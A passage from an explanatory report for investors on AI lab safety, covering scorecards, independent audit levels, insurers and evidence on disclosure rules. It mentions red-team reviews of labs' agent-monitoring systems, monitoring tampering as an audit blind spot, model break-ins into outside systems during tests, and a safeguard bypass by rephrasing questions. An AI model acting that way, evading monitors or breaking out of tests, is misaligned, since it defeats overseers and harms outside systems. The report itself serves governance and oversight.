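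Investors use similar rankings of technology companies. Ranking Digital Rights, a research project that scores companies on privacy and freedom of expression, has supplied evidence for shareholder proposals at large internet companies. The World Benchmarking Alliance, a non-profit that ranks companies on social and environmental goals, brings together investors who press technology companies to adopt and publish principles for ethical AI. This investor group, which includes the asset managers Candriam and Fidelity International, tracks companies' progress using the alliance's benchmark. The investors can therefore make a shared request and easily see which companies have complied. However, a company can meet a request for published principles without changing how it tests its models.

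Shareholders can also win support without a safety score. In 2024 the AFL-CIO, a federation of US trade unions, asked Apple to report on its use of AI and any ethical guidelines it had adopted. The proposal failed but got about 37% of the vote. A similar proposal would be harder to pass at Anthropic, or at Alphabet or Meta, where the founders control most of the votes.

For now, investors can get more from scorecards by using them to write questions than by comparing total scores. The Future of Life Institute could not find out which body inside Google DeepMind can stop a release without the executives' consent, and any Alphabet shareholder could ask the company. The institute also criticised OpenAI for letting its leaders override its Safety Advisory Group, so an investor could ask how often they have done so. SaferAI published its reasons and a suggested improvement for every company on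 every criterion, 780 in all. A small fund with no AI expert could pick the three suggestions it considers most important for a lab and ask whether and when the lab will adopt them.

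## Getting safety claims checked by independent auditors

An independent auditor checks a lab's safety claims against non-public information. The auditor may read incident reports, search test logs and question the staff who ran the tests, whereas people who grade labs for scorecards mostly read what the labs have published. A good auditor also states how confident they are in their conclusion and what the audit left out.

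*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage et al., January 2026) is the most detailed plan for such audits. According to Fortune (2026), it came out alongside the launch of AVERI, a non-profit that OpenAI's former policy chief founded to promote independent audits. Some of the co-authors work for organisations that evaluate or insure AI systems, so they might gain if audits became common.

### What an audit would cover

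Brundage and colleagues want auditors to look at four kinds of danger: deliberate misuse, unintended model behavior, theft or tampering, and harm from people's interactions with AI, such as emotional dependence. For each one, the auditor would verify the lab's own claims and also compare its practice with its policies, the law and industry best practice. Verifying claims is not enough, because a lab might claim very little, as in their example, "we thought about safety before deploying this system".

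They also want auditors to examine the whole company. An auditor who studied only a lab's main chatbot might correctly find it well protected but miss an internal model with fewer safeguards. The lab might also loosen a filter the week after the audit, or protect its customers' accounts well but not its model weights. Auditors should therefore look at how the lab makes decisions and uses its computing hardware, as well as at its models. Hardware records can reveal a training run the lab didn't mention, because the lab could not account for some of its computing power.

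Auditors would see trade secrets, so they might work on the lab's premises or on devices the lab monitors. But the lab should not be able to watch the auditors' tests, because it could then train its next model to pass them. If the lab refuses access without a good reason, the auditors should draw an unfavourable conclusion, as financial auditors do.

### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues propose four "AI Assurance Levels" for rating how far readers can rely on an audit. The cost figures are their own rough estimates.

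| Level | Time and cost | What auditors can use | What they could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000 to $600,000 | Several versions of one system, some internal documents, interviews with key staff | Deliberate concealment, and gaps between the documents and what staff actually do |
| 2: moderate | Several months; $1 million or more | Samples of test logs, information on past incidents, records of release decisions, interviews across the company | Problems in records they did not sample, and long-running concealment |
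| 3: high | Several years; several million dollars a year | All models, internal messages about safety, continuous monitoring | Very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring |
| 4: very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Several independent teams, surprise inspections, tamper-evident records | Methods of evasion that nobody has yet thought of |

At level 1, an auditor might report that in three weeks it found no evidence that a system could reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. At level 2, the auditor might report that it repeated some of the lab's own tests and confirmed that the lab followed its release rules. The level 2 report is much more useful to an investor, because a level 1 auditor takes most of what the lab says on trust. Level 2 auditors also have access to most of the information that investors lack, including past incidents and the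 reasons for release decisions.

Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 for all leading models and level 2 soon for the most advanced companies. When they wrote, they thought levels 3 and 4 were not yet feasible but might become feasible in 2027 with heavy investment. At every level, they want an audit's conclusion to lapse once the lab changes something important, so investors can check whether it has an expiry date.

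### What a pass is worth

One of the main arguments for audits is the lemons problem, in which buyers who can't judge quality won't pay extra for it, so sellers have less reason to provide it. A shared audit would also save each investor from investigating every lab.

How well an audit separates careful labs from careless ones depends on how often the auditors are right. In the earlier example, half the labs were careful, a stake was worth 100 in a careful lab and 70 in a careless one, and a careful lab needed a price of at least 90. Suppose careful labs pass an audit 90% of the time and careless ones 30%. Out of 100 labs of each kind, 90 careful ones and 30 careless ones would pass. Of those 120 labs, 75% are careful, so a pass raises the price from 85 to 92.5, more than the 90 a careful lab needs.

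Failing the audit cuts the chance that a lab is careful to 12.5% and the price to 73.75. A careful lab has a 10% risk of failing, so before the audit it can expect an average price of 90.6. That leaves it only 0.6 to pay for the audit. But if 100 stands for $1 trillion, 0.6 is $6 billion, far more than any of the four levels would cost.

This result does not hold under a laxer audit. Investors will pay 90 only if at least two-thirds of the labs that pass are careful. If half of all labs are careful, careful labs must therefore pass at least twice as often as careless ones.

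| Audit | Careful labs that pass | Careless labs that pass | Share of passing labs that are careful | Price after a pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 90% | 30% | 75% | 92.5 |
| Lax | 95% | 60% | 61% | 88.4 |
| Almost everyone passes | 100% | 90% | 53% | 85.8 |
| Strict, but a lab can hide one failure and try again | 99% | 51% | 66% | 89.8 |

Careful labs can cover their costs only under the strict audit with no hidden second try. Under the other audits, these labs would leave the market or stop spending on safety, and once investors realised this, a pass would be worth nothing. But careful and careless labs alike are more likely to pass the lax audit than the strict one, so every lab has a reason to choose the lax audit unless investors can tell the two apart.

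These pass rates are invented, and nobody has measured the real ones. Brundage and colleagues suggest starting by having a second auditor repeat an audit with the same access to see whether the conclusions match.

### What exists in late 2026

So far, the closest thing to these audits is work by a few outside evaluators with deep access. For example, METR (2026) reported in March on a three-week test of Anthropic's agent monitoring. Anthropic also made staff available to answer the tester's questions. The test found weaknesses, some of which Anthropic had fixed by the time METR reported. None of the weaknesses severely undermined the main claims in Anthropic's risk report.

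METR published a similar review of OpenAI in October, *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems*. Two researchers, one from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, spent three weeks testing the system OpenAI used to watch its internal agents. They had deep access and found gaps. OpenAI now monitors every evaluation and every reinforcement learning run (training by trial and reward) for models at least as capable as its GPT-6 Astra.

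An investor can learn more about actual practice from these two reviews than from a letter grade. But each review lasted three weeks and covered one part of one company, and neither ended in a pass or a fail. The evaluators also depend on the labs' goodwill. METR's separate investigation of the Hugging Face break-in was meant to last two days at OpenAI's offices, but the data was too limited, and METR could go further only because OpenAI invited it back twice.

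Government testers in Britain and the United States also examine some models before release, but investors have no right to the full results. Brundage and colleagues doubt that governments could do most of the auditing, because they struggle to hire enough experts and to keep up with new models. The researchers prefer private auditors under public supervision, as in financial auditing.

In July 2026 Illinois became the first state to require audits of AI labs (Levi, Ridgway et al., 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). From January 2028, a lab with more than $500 million in annual revenue will need an independent audit every year, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins. Carahsoft, which sells technology to governments, adds that the auditor must have no financial interest in the lab, and that a summary and a redacted report must be published within 30 days. The auditor will check whether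 the lab complies with its own safety framework, so a lab with a vague framework may pass easily.

California has started by regulating auditors. According to the Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, one new law creates a state register and bars anyone not on it from offering AI audits. Another calls for a state agency to convene working groups to write standards.

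*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that two of the three main bills on advanced AI in Congress rely on independent verifiers, while the third would place government evaluators inside the labs. OpenAI supports compulsory outside reviews, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*.

The nearest deadline comes from a voluntary agreement with the White House. Six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI's owner SpaceX, have agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026 (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). The agreement sets no date for the auditors to finish. Each company also aims to have an independent committee of its board meet by the end of January to review compliance. The head of Schellman, a firm that sells AI assurance,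 sees a "giant loophole" in the deal and asks who will audit the auditors (Desai, 2026, *Schellman CEO*). Desai's firm would benefit from stricter rules, but the question is fair. From January, investors can ask each company whom it hired and what that auditor will check.

### Insurers as checkers

An insurer that covers a lab's accidents loses money if the lab is careless, so it has good reason to check. Suppose a policy covers $500 million of losses from a serious accident, and the yearly chance of one is again 1% at a careful lab and 5% at a careless one. Leaving aside the insurer's costs and profit, a fair premium would be $5 million for the careful lab and $25 million for the careless one. An insurer that could not tell them apart would charge both $15 million, and careful labs might go without cover.

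If a lab passed the strict audit, the fair premium would fall to $10 million. The $5 million saved would pay for several level 2 audits. Brundage and colleagues hope premiums will also become a public measure of risk. They point out that insurance against cyberattacks struggled at first, until standard security assessments gave insurers enough data.

No insurer is publicly known to have made a leading lab's cover depend on a safety audit. Some insurers have moved to exclude harm caused by AI from their policies, and others have begun to sell special cover for it. The AI Underwriting Company has proposed a standard that would let insurers offer better terms to businesses that use audited models.

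Insurers also have little financial reason to prevent damage beyond a policy's limit. Under a $500 million policy, an accident that does $1 billion of damage costs the insurer as much as one that does $100 billion. Brundage and colleagues accept that insurance suits the everyday risks of using AI better than the deeply uncertain risks of developing it. An investor can still ask a lab whether its insurance policies explicitly cover harm caused by its models, what they exclude, and what the insurer asked to see.

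### Five decisions before an audit

Investors with enough leverage to ask for an audit should first decide which claim the audit will check. An auditor can check a specific statement, such as the warranty suggested earlier about models entering outside systems, but cannot confirm a claim as broad as "our models are safe". The claim should explicitly cover unreleased models and private tests.

Labs usually pay for their own audits, which may make auditors more lenient. Bond ratings rose when the rating agencies began to charge the companies they rated. Brundage and colleagues say that the fee must never depend on the result, but that this is not enough because an auditor may still hope for more work from the same client. At level 3 and above, they want the money to come from someone other than the lab. Investors could afford to pay. A $1 million audit would have cost the investors in Anthropic's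 May 2026 round about 15 cents for every $10,000 they put in.

An audit's accuracy may depend on who chooses and pays the auditor. Brundage and colleagues cite an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat by Esther Duflo and three other economists. Factories there had picked and paid their own pollution auditors, who often reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figure was higher. For some factories, the economists assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had others recheck some of their readings. The auditors then reported more truthfully, and the factories polluted less. The economists made all these changes together, so it is unclear which mattered most. Investors could copy the random assignment by agreeing with the lab on three acceptable firms and choosing one at random.

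Investors also need to settle who reads the report. Under the 2026 proposal, the lab's board and senior executives get the full report, while outsiders get a summary that the auditor confirms is fair. An investor who wants more has to negotiate for it, perhaps through a jointly appointed expert.

Brundage and colleagues would let a lab that fails an audit fix the problems before the results come out. This is good for safety, but a lab that failed badly and made repairs could then look the same as one that passed the first time. The contract should therefore require the lab to disclose both the first result and the repair, set a date for the same auditor to return, and let investors hold back any later instalments until then. It should also treat an audit that the lab cuts short as a failure.

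### Objections to relying on audits

Auditing standards are still immature. Brundage and colleagues admit that no generally accepted and sufficiently detailed criteria exist for auditing the leading models. Krywko, in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, warns that the models are changing faster than the methods for evaluating them. This is a serious problem when an auditor has to judge whether a new model is dangerous, but much less so when the auditor has to establish whether a lab ran a promised test or how many break-ins it recorded. Investors could start with factual claims like these and leave the harder judgements until the methods improve.

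Qualified auditors are also scarce, and many of the people who know enough own shares in a lab. In other industries, a client that provides 10% or 15% of an audit firm's fees counts as a threat to the firm's independence. An audit firm with only a handful of leading labs to serve could hardly keep each client below that share. Brundage and colleagues propose bringing in academics and letting firms combine specialists under one lead auditor, who could not hold shares in the lab. Recent lab employees could still help with narrow technical tasks. These ideas are sensible but will take time, and several large companies are looking for an auditor this month, so some of the first audits may well be shallow.

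Labs might also shop around for a lenient auditor, and the last row of the audit table shows that one hidden second try is enough to make the result unreliable. Standard contract terms would help, as would publicly recording every audit when it starts, so that investors would notice any that never produced a result. California's register will list auditors, but it will not show which ones a lab tried first and dropped.

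The last objection is that investors will read too much into a pass. Financial auditors have long had this problem, because the public tends to think a clean audit rules out fraud, while auditors promise much less. Enron's auditors approved its books before it collapsed. Stating the level, exclusions and expiry date on the first page would help careful readers, but it would not stop a lab from advertising that it had "passed an independent safety audit". An investor who sees that phrase should first ask for the level, since a lab could conceal almost everything and still pass at level 1.

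### Whether an audit would find the example incident

A level 1 audit would probably miss the example incident. The auditors would study one system, most likely a released one, but the break-in happened in a private test of another. They would also ask managers for a signed statement, but managers who had never heard of the incident would sign it in good faith.

At level 2, the auditors would see the lab's records of past incidents. If the engineers had written up the break-in, the auditors could check that the lab had fixed the fault and told the other company. If the engineers had recorded it as a network fault, the auditors would have to find it in the test logs, and sampling is a poor way to find rare events. Anthropic found three break-ins in 141,006 test runs. If each took place in a single run, a random sample of 1,000 runs would have had only about a 2% chance of including any of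 them. The investors should therefore have the auditors confirm that the lab has searched all its logs, and test that search by planting a few fake break-ins.

Level 3 auditors, with continuous monitoring, might notice the break-in within days. No lab is known to have had an audit at that level.

Investors would learn about the break-in late even from a successful level 2 audit. If the audit took place every spring and the break-in happened in June, they might not read about it for almost a year, and a short public summary might leave it out. The safety reporting clause drafted earlier would get them a notice within nine days, but only if someone senior at the lab knew about the break-in and reported it honestly. The audit and the clause work best together, with the auditors checking each year that the lab's quarterly statements left nothing out.

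## Deciding how far safety information should change price or terms

An audit or a reporting clause is worth paying for only if the investor might act on what it reveals. An investor who learns that a lab is careless can pay less, invest in stages, demand conditions, vote against management, sell, or decline to invest, though few investors have all six options.

### What each kind of investor can do

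| Option | Small holder of a listed lab | Lead investor in a private lab | Index fund |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay less | Only by waiting for the market price to fall | Can negotiate the valuation | Pays the market price |
| Stage the money | Can buy gradually, but this gives no leverage | Can tie each instalment to a test or an audit | No |
| Demand conditions | Can ask, but the lab can ignore the request | Yes, if the lab needs the money | Can ask, but cannot threaten to stay away |
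| Vote | Yes, with almost no weight | Yes, and may also have a veto over some decisions | Yes, often with a large block |
| Sell | At any time | Usually only with the lab's consent | Only when the lab leaves the index or savers withdraw money |
| Decline to invest | Yes, but nobody notices | Yes, and other investors may ask why | No |

A lead investor might pay $400 million of a $1 billion investment now and the other $600 million only after an auditor confirms that the lab has repaired its test environment. Paying in stages suits an investor who has doubts about a lab but doesn't want to miss the round. It also preserves some leverage over the lab after the first payment.

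An index fund buys every company on a published list, usually in proportion to its size, so it cannot avoid a careless lab that is on the list. Reuters' *Anthropic's post-debut stumble delivers reality check for AI trade* (2026) cites an estimate that index funds could buy up to 30% of Anthropic's shares by the end of the year. The funds can still vote and talk to management, but Anthropic's founders can outvote them on general matters.

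Selling is easy for a small holder but probably achieves the least. Someone else buys the shares, perhaps at a slightly lower price, and the lab loses no cash. The buyer also gets the voting rights and may care less about safety. Selling hurts a lab mainly if it lowers the share price before the lab next raises money or pays its staff in shares.

Amazon appears to have used a seventh option, telling the government. In June 2026 Anthropic took two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, offline after the US Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using them. *Anthropic's IPO pitch has a new problem* (Roytburg, 2026) cites press reports that Amazon's researchers had found they could get information about software vulnerabilities out of Fable by rephrasing a question, and that Amazon took this to the White House. According to some reports, Amazon told Anthropic first. Anthropic called the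 vulnerabilities minor and said rival models could find the same ones.

The case shows that a large partner will not always keep quiet to protect its investment. It is weaker evidence that partners watch labs on behalf of other shareholders, because Amazon sells competing models and may have had mixed motives. It also shows that a government's reaction can cost a lab more than the fault itself.

### What care is worth to shareholders

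Suppose a lab is worth $1 trillion, and a serious incident would cost its shareholders 20% of that, or $200 billion. Suppose also that the yearly chance of such an incident is 3% if the lab is careless and 1% if it is careful. The expected loss is then $6 billion a year at a careless lab and $2 billion at a careful one, so care is worth about $4 billion a year to shareholders.

Care also costs money, mostly by delaying products. Suppose a new model would add $20 billion a year to the lab's revenue, half of it profit. Each month of delay would cost about $830 million, so shareholders would accept almost five months of delay a year in exchange for the lower risk. But if the delay also let a rival take customers worth 0.5% of the lab's value, that alone would cost $5 billion, and an informed investor who cared only about returns would want the lab to be less careful. Customers who pay more for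 safer models, as in Tsoy's analysis, would offset some of the cost, but not necessarily all of it.

The result depends heavily on numbers that nobody knows.

| Assumption | Loss to shareholders | Yearly chance if careless | Yearly chance if careful | Value of care per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting example | 20% | 3% | 1% | $4 billion |
| Investors soon forgive incidents | 5% | 3% | 1% | $1 billion |
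| Care helps less | 20% | 3% | 2% | $2 billion |
| Carelessness is more dangerous | 20% | 6% | 1% | $10 billion |
| An incident destroys the company | 100% | 3% | 1% | $20 billion |

Little evidence supports any particular estimate of the loss. *How artificial intelligence incidents affect banks and financial services firms?* (2024) puts the average short-term loss after an AI incident at 21%, excluding other influences on the share price. That is close to the 20% in the example, but it is based on only five US companies, none of which is an AI lab.

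To turn a yearly cost into a discount on the price, an investor has to guess how long the lab will stay careless. If the lab never improved, and the investor discounted future losses at 10% a year, a cost of $4 billion a year would equal $40 billion today, or 4% of the lab's value. If the lab reformed after a year, the price discount would be about 0.4%. The lemons example assumed a far bigger gap, with careless labs worth 30% less than careful ones. For the same method to produce that gap, an incident would have to wipe out the shareholders and be three percentage points more likely every year at the careless lab.

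Even a 4% discount would be hard to detect in a share price. Anthropic's shares fell 8.5% on their first full day of trading, during a general selloff in AI stocks (Almazora, 2026, *Anthropic stock sinks 8.5% as AI selloff swamps record-setting IPO*).

News of the example incident would justify an even smaller discount. Under the earlier assumptions, it would raise the chance that the lab is careless from 50% to 75%, which would raise the expected loss from $4 billion to $5 billion a year. Even if the lab never changed, the extra $1 billion a year would lower the price by only 1%.

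A lead investor putting in $1 billion could therefore ask for a $10 million discount, but might do better to ask for an audit and repairs. If these were certain to make a careless lab careful, they would save shareholders an average of $3 billion a year, which is 75% of $4 billion. The lead investor's share would be $3 million a year, enough to pay for a $1 million audit. Someone with $10,000 of shares would gain $30 a year, which is barely worth the time it takes to read the auditor's report.

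### Harm that shareholders do not pay for

These sums count only what shareholders lose, which in a disaster could be a small part of the damage. Shareholders have limited liability, meaning that they can lose the value of their shares but do not have to pay the company's debts. Suppose a disaster would do $10 trillion of damage, and a precaution would cut its yearly chance from 0.2% to 0.1%. The precaution would prevent $10 billion of damage a year on average. But the shareholders of a $1 trillion lab cannot lose more than $1 trillion, so the precaution would save them only $1 billion a year. They would have no financial reason to spend $2 billion a year on it, even though it would prevent five times that much damage.

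Smaller harms can also cost shareholders nothing if nobody can make the company pay. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) matched 1,901 AI incidents with the stock-market filings of the companies that supplied or used the systems. Companies mentioned the type of risk involved, either before the incident or in their next regular filing, for 67% of system failures, such as false answers and security weaknesses, but for only 2% of harms to society, such as disinformation and damage to the news media. For example, changes to Google's search algorithms in 2024 cut traffic to independent Turkish news sites by 60–80%, but Alphabet did not mention that type of risk in its filings before or afterwards.

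Allmendinger and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that harms that are spread across society rarely give any one person a claim against the company. Companies left out the relevant risk in 42% of fraud cases. Many of these cases involved scams on platforms that the law largely shields from liability for what others post, which fits this explanation. The researchers could see what companies disclosed but not what the incidents cost them, so some of the missing risks may have been expensive. They also had to exclude private companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic.

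Competition can also make carelessness profitable. Suppose two equally good labs are racing to release a model that will add $50 billion to the winner's value. Either lab can raise its chance of winning from 50% to 60% by skipping some tests. That is worth $5 billion, more than the $4 billion in expected losses that the tests prevent. Shareholders in each lab would therefore prefer to skip the tests, whatever the other lab does. If both labs skip them, each still has a 50% chance of winning, but its expected losses are $4 billion higher.

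### Owners who hold the whole market

An investor that owned both labs would want both to run the tests, because it would gain nothing from one beating the other. Similarly, a fund that holds shares in every large company has a financial reason to care about much of the harm outside the AI industry.

Suppose such a fund owns 5% of every large listed company, and the incident that costs the lab's shareholders $200 billion also costs other listed companies $600 billion. Care at the lab is then worth $16 billion a year to the stock market as a whole. The fund's share is $800 million, of which only $200 million comes from its stake in the lab. The fund should therefore be willing to accept a much longer product delay than an investor who owns only the lab.

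This argument is weakened by the fact that a lot of harm never affects a share price. If an accident killed people, exposed private messages or bankrupted small family businesses, the fund might lose very little. The fund also owns companies that would benefit from getting better AI sooner. If a six-month delay cost them $20 billion in lost productivity, the fund could want less care than the lab's other shareholders.

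The fund's managers have less to gain from a careful lab than the savers whose money they manage. An index fund might charge 0.05% of its assets a year. If its managers persuaded the lab to be careful and this saved the fund $800 million, they would earn an extra $400,000 in fees, which might pay for one or two specialists. Rival funds that hold the same shares would benefit without paying anything. Diversified owners are therefore more likely to support a request that costs little and that somebody else has drafted, such as one for a standard incident report, than to investigate labs themselves.

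In standard finance theory, diversified investors don't need a higher return for bearing a risk specific to one company, but they should still subtract the expected loss from the price. *Are AI Risks Priced in the U.S. Stock Market?* (Shen, 2026) used 7,787 *Wall Street Journal* articles to test whether shares that are sensitive to news about AI risks earn different returns. Of the four kinds of news tested, only the one labelled misinformation had a reliable effect, and its peaks mostly reflected news about AI laws and policy. The four did not include AI system failures, the category closest to a lab accident. Investors may therefore be paying more attention to what governments will do about AI than to how carefully companies build it.

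### Whether compulsory disclosure changes conduct

The best evidence that disclosure to investors can make companies safer comes from American mines. The Dodd–Frank Act of 2010 made listed mine owners include their safety records in their financial reports. The SEC's *Mine Safety Disclosure* (2011) lists what they must report, including certain violations, fines and deaths. They must also file an event report when inspectors issue an imminent danger order, which signals a particularly serious breach.

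Christensen, Floyd and colleagues (2017), in *The real effects of mandated information on social responsibility in financial reports*, compared mines whose owners had to follow this rule with mines whose owners did not. The rule revealed almost nothing new, because both groups' safety records were already public on a government website. Any effect it had would therefore come from putting the records in front of investors.

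Chicago Booth's *Is Dodd-Frank an Instrument of Social Change?* reports that safety citations fell by about 11% and injuries by 13% at mines covered by the rule, relative to other mines. Productivity fell by 0.9%. Mutual funds cut their holdings more than twice as much when a company disclosed an imminent danger order in an event report as when the order appeared only on the website. Christensen and colleagues conclude that greater awareness among investors probably explains the safety improvement.

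The effect on share prices is less certain. *Can Securities Regulation Solve Social Problems?*, an earlier version of the study, links the disclosure of an imminent danger order to an average 0.39% fall in a company's value. Chicago Booth uses a different measure and reports that the median price reaction was 1.4 percentage points worse when a citation appeared in an event report as well as on the website.

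In *Academics Assess Benefits of Disclosure as Tool for Social Change*, Woody objects that the rule covers only listed companies, although miners at unlisted companies face the same dangers, and that using securities law for social aims strains the idea of materiality. A rule for AI labs that relied on stock-market filings would also miss unlisted companies, so it would cover Anthropic but not OpenAI.

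Evidence from coal mining also suggests that more care is not always worth its cost. *Productivity, Safety, and Regulation in Underground Coal Mining* finds that in the second year after a disaster, other mines in the same state had accident rates 18–80% lower and productivity 11% lower. Using standard values for lives and injuries, the researchers estimated that the lost output cost 2.51 times as much as the extra safety was worth. The disclosure rule had a much smaller effect on output, but the coal study suggests that reactions to bad news are not always improvements.

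The evidence on pollution is more mixed. Since 1987 US factories have had to report their emissions of listed chemicals to a public register, the Toxics Release Inventory. In *Pollution as News*, Hamilton (1995) studied how journalists and the stock market reacted to the figures. Such research has generally found that shares in heavily polluting companies did worse than expected after the figures came out. In 1997 the economists Shameek Konar and Mark Cohen found that the companies whose shares fell most went on to cut their emissions.

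Investors' reactions differed between industries. *The informational value of Toxics Release Inventory performance* (Connors, Johnston and Gao, 2013) found that investors rewarded electricity companies for cutting emissions and penalised chemical companies for increasing them.

Total reported emissions fell by more than 40% in the register's first eleven years, but other pollution rules also applied during this time. *Public Disclosure of Private Information as a Tool for Regulating Environmental Emissions* therefore investigates whether disclosure caused the fall, using data on individual oil refineries. Companies also estimate many of the figures themselves, so a change in method can lower reported emissions without lowering actual emissions.

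The closest comparison for disclosing AI incidents is the SEC's (2023) four-day rule on reporting material cyberattacks. The law firm Debevoise (2025) counted only 26 companies that reported under the rule in roughly its first 14 months. In many early reports, companies said the attack had no material effect. Greenberg Traurig's *SEC Cybersecurity Disclosure Trends* (2025) notes that companies gave few details, and that SEC staff told them in May 2024 that they were using the reporting form for immaterial attacks.

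Block (2025), in *Market Reactions to Material Cybersecurity Incidents*, measured share prices around 54 of these reports. Shares fell by an average of 3.07% from the day before a report to five trading days after it. Shares in companies worth less than $2 billion fell by 7.49%, while shares in larger companies rose by 0.43%. The sample is small, and Block did not adjust for movements in the wider market. Still, the result gives little reason to expect that a short notice about a contained incident would cost a trillion-dollar lab much. It also doesn't show whether the rule has made companies more secure, because Block measured only share prices.

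### How AI labs differ from mines

A safety improvement would be much harder to detect at AI labs than at mines. Christensen and colleagues could compare many mines, and injuries were common enough to count. Ten careless labs, each with the 3% yearly chance of a serious incident from the pricing example, would together have about one such incident every three years. If disclosure cut the risk by 13%, as it cut injuries in mines, it would prevent one incident every 26 years. Nobody could distinguish that reduction from luck, although it would be worth about $800 million a year to each lab's shareholders.

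Mines also have an agreed measure of safety. Government inspectors visit them and issue citations under the same law, so researchers can compare mines by citations per hour of inspection. AI labs mostly count their own incidents, and a lab's count could fall because it searched its records less thoroughly. The rate of break-ins per 100,000 test runs would be a better starting point, as long as an auditor checked how each lab had searched.

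*Governing AI Through SEC Disclosure* (Strauss, O'Reilly and colleagues, 2025) proposes copying the cyber rule for AI, so that companies would have to report material incidents within four days. Experience with cyberattacks suggests that this would produce few reports, because companies would still decide which incidents were material, a choice the mining rule does not give mine owners.

Disclosure may also need to be combined with fines or lawsuits, particularly when the harm falls on outsiders. Allmendinger and colleagues mention several companies that changed their conduct after an AI incident. Meta shut down face recognition on Facebook eight months after a court approved a $650 million privacy settlement, and the self-driving car company Cruise recalled the software in all 950 of its vehicles after an accident in 2023. The researchers attribute such changes to pressure from courts, regulators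 or the press rather than to anything the companies had told their investors. If a lab expected to pay for the damage it did to others, a serious incident would cost its shareholders more than the 20% in the pricing example, giving them reason to accept longer delays.
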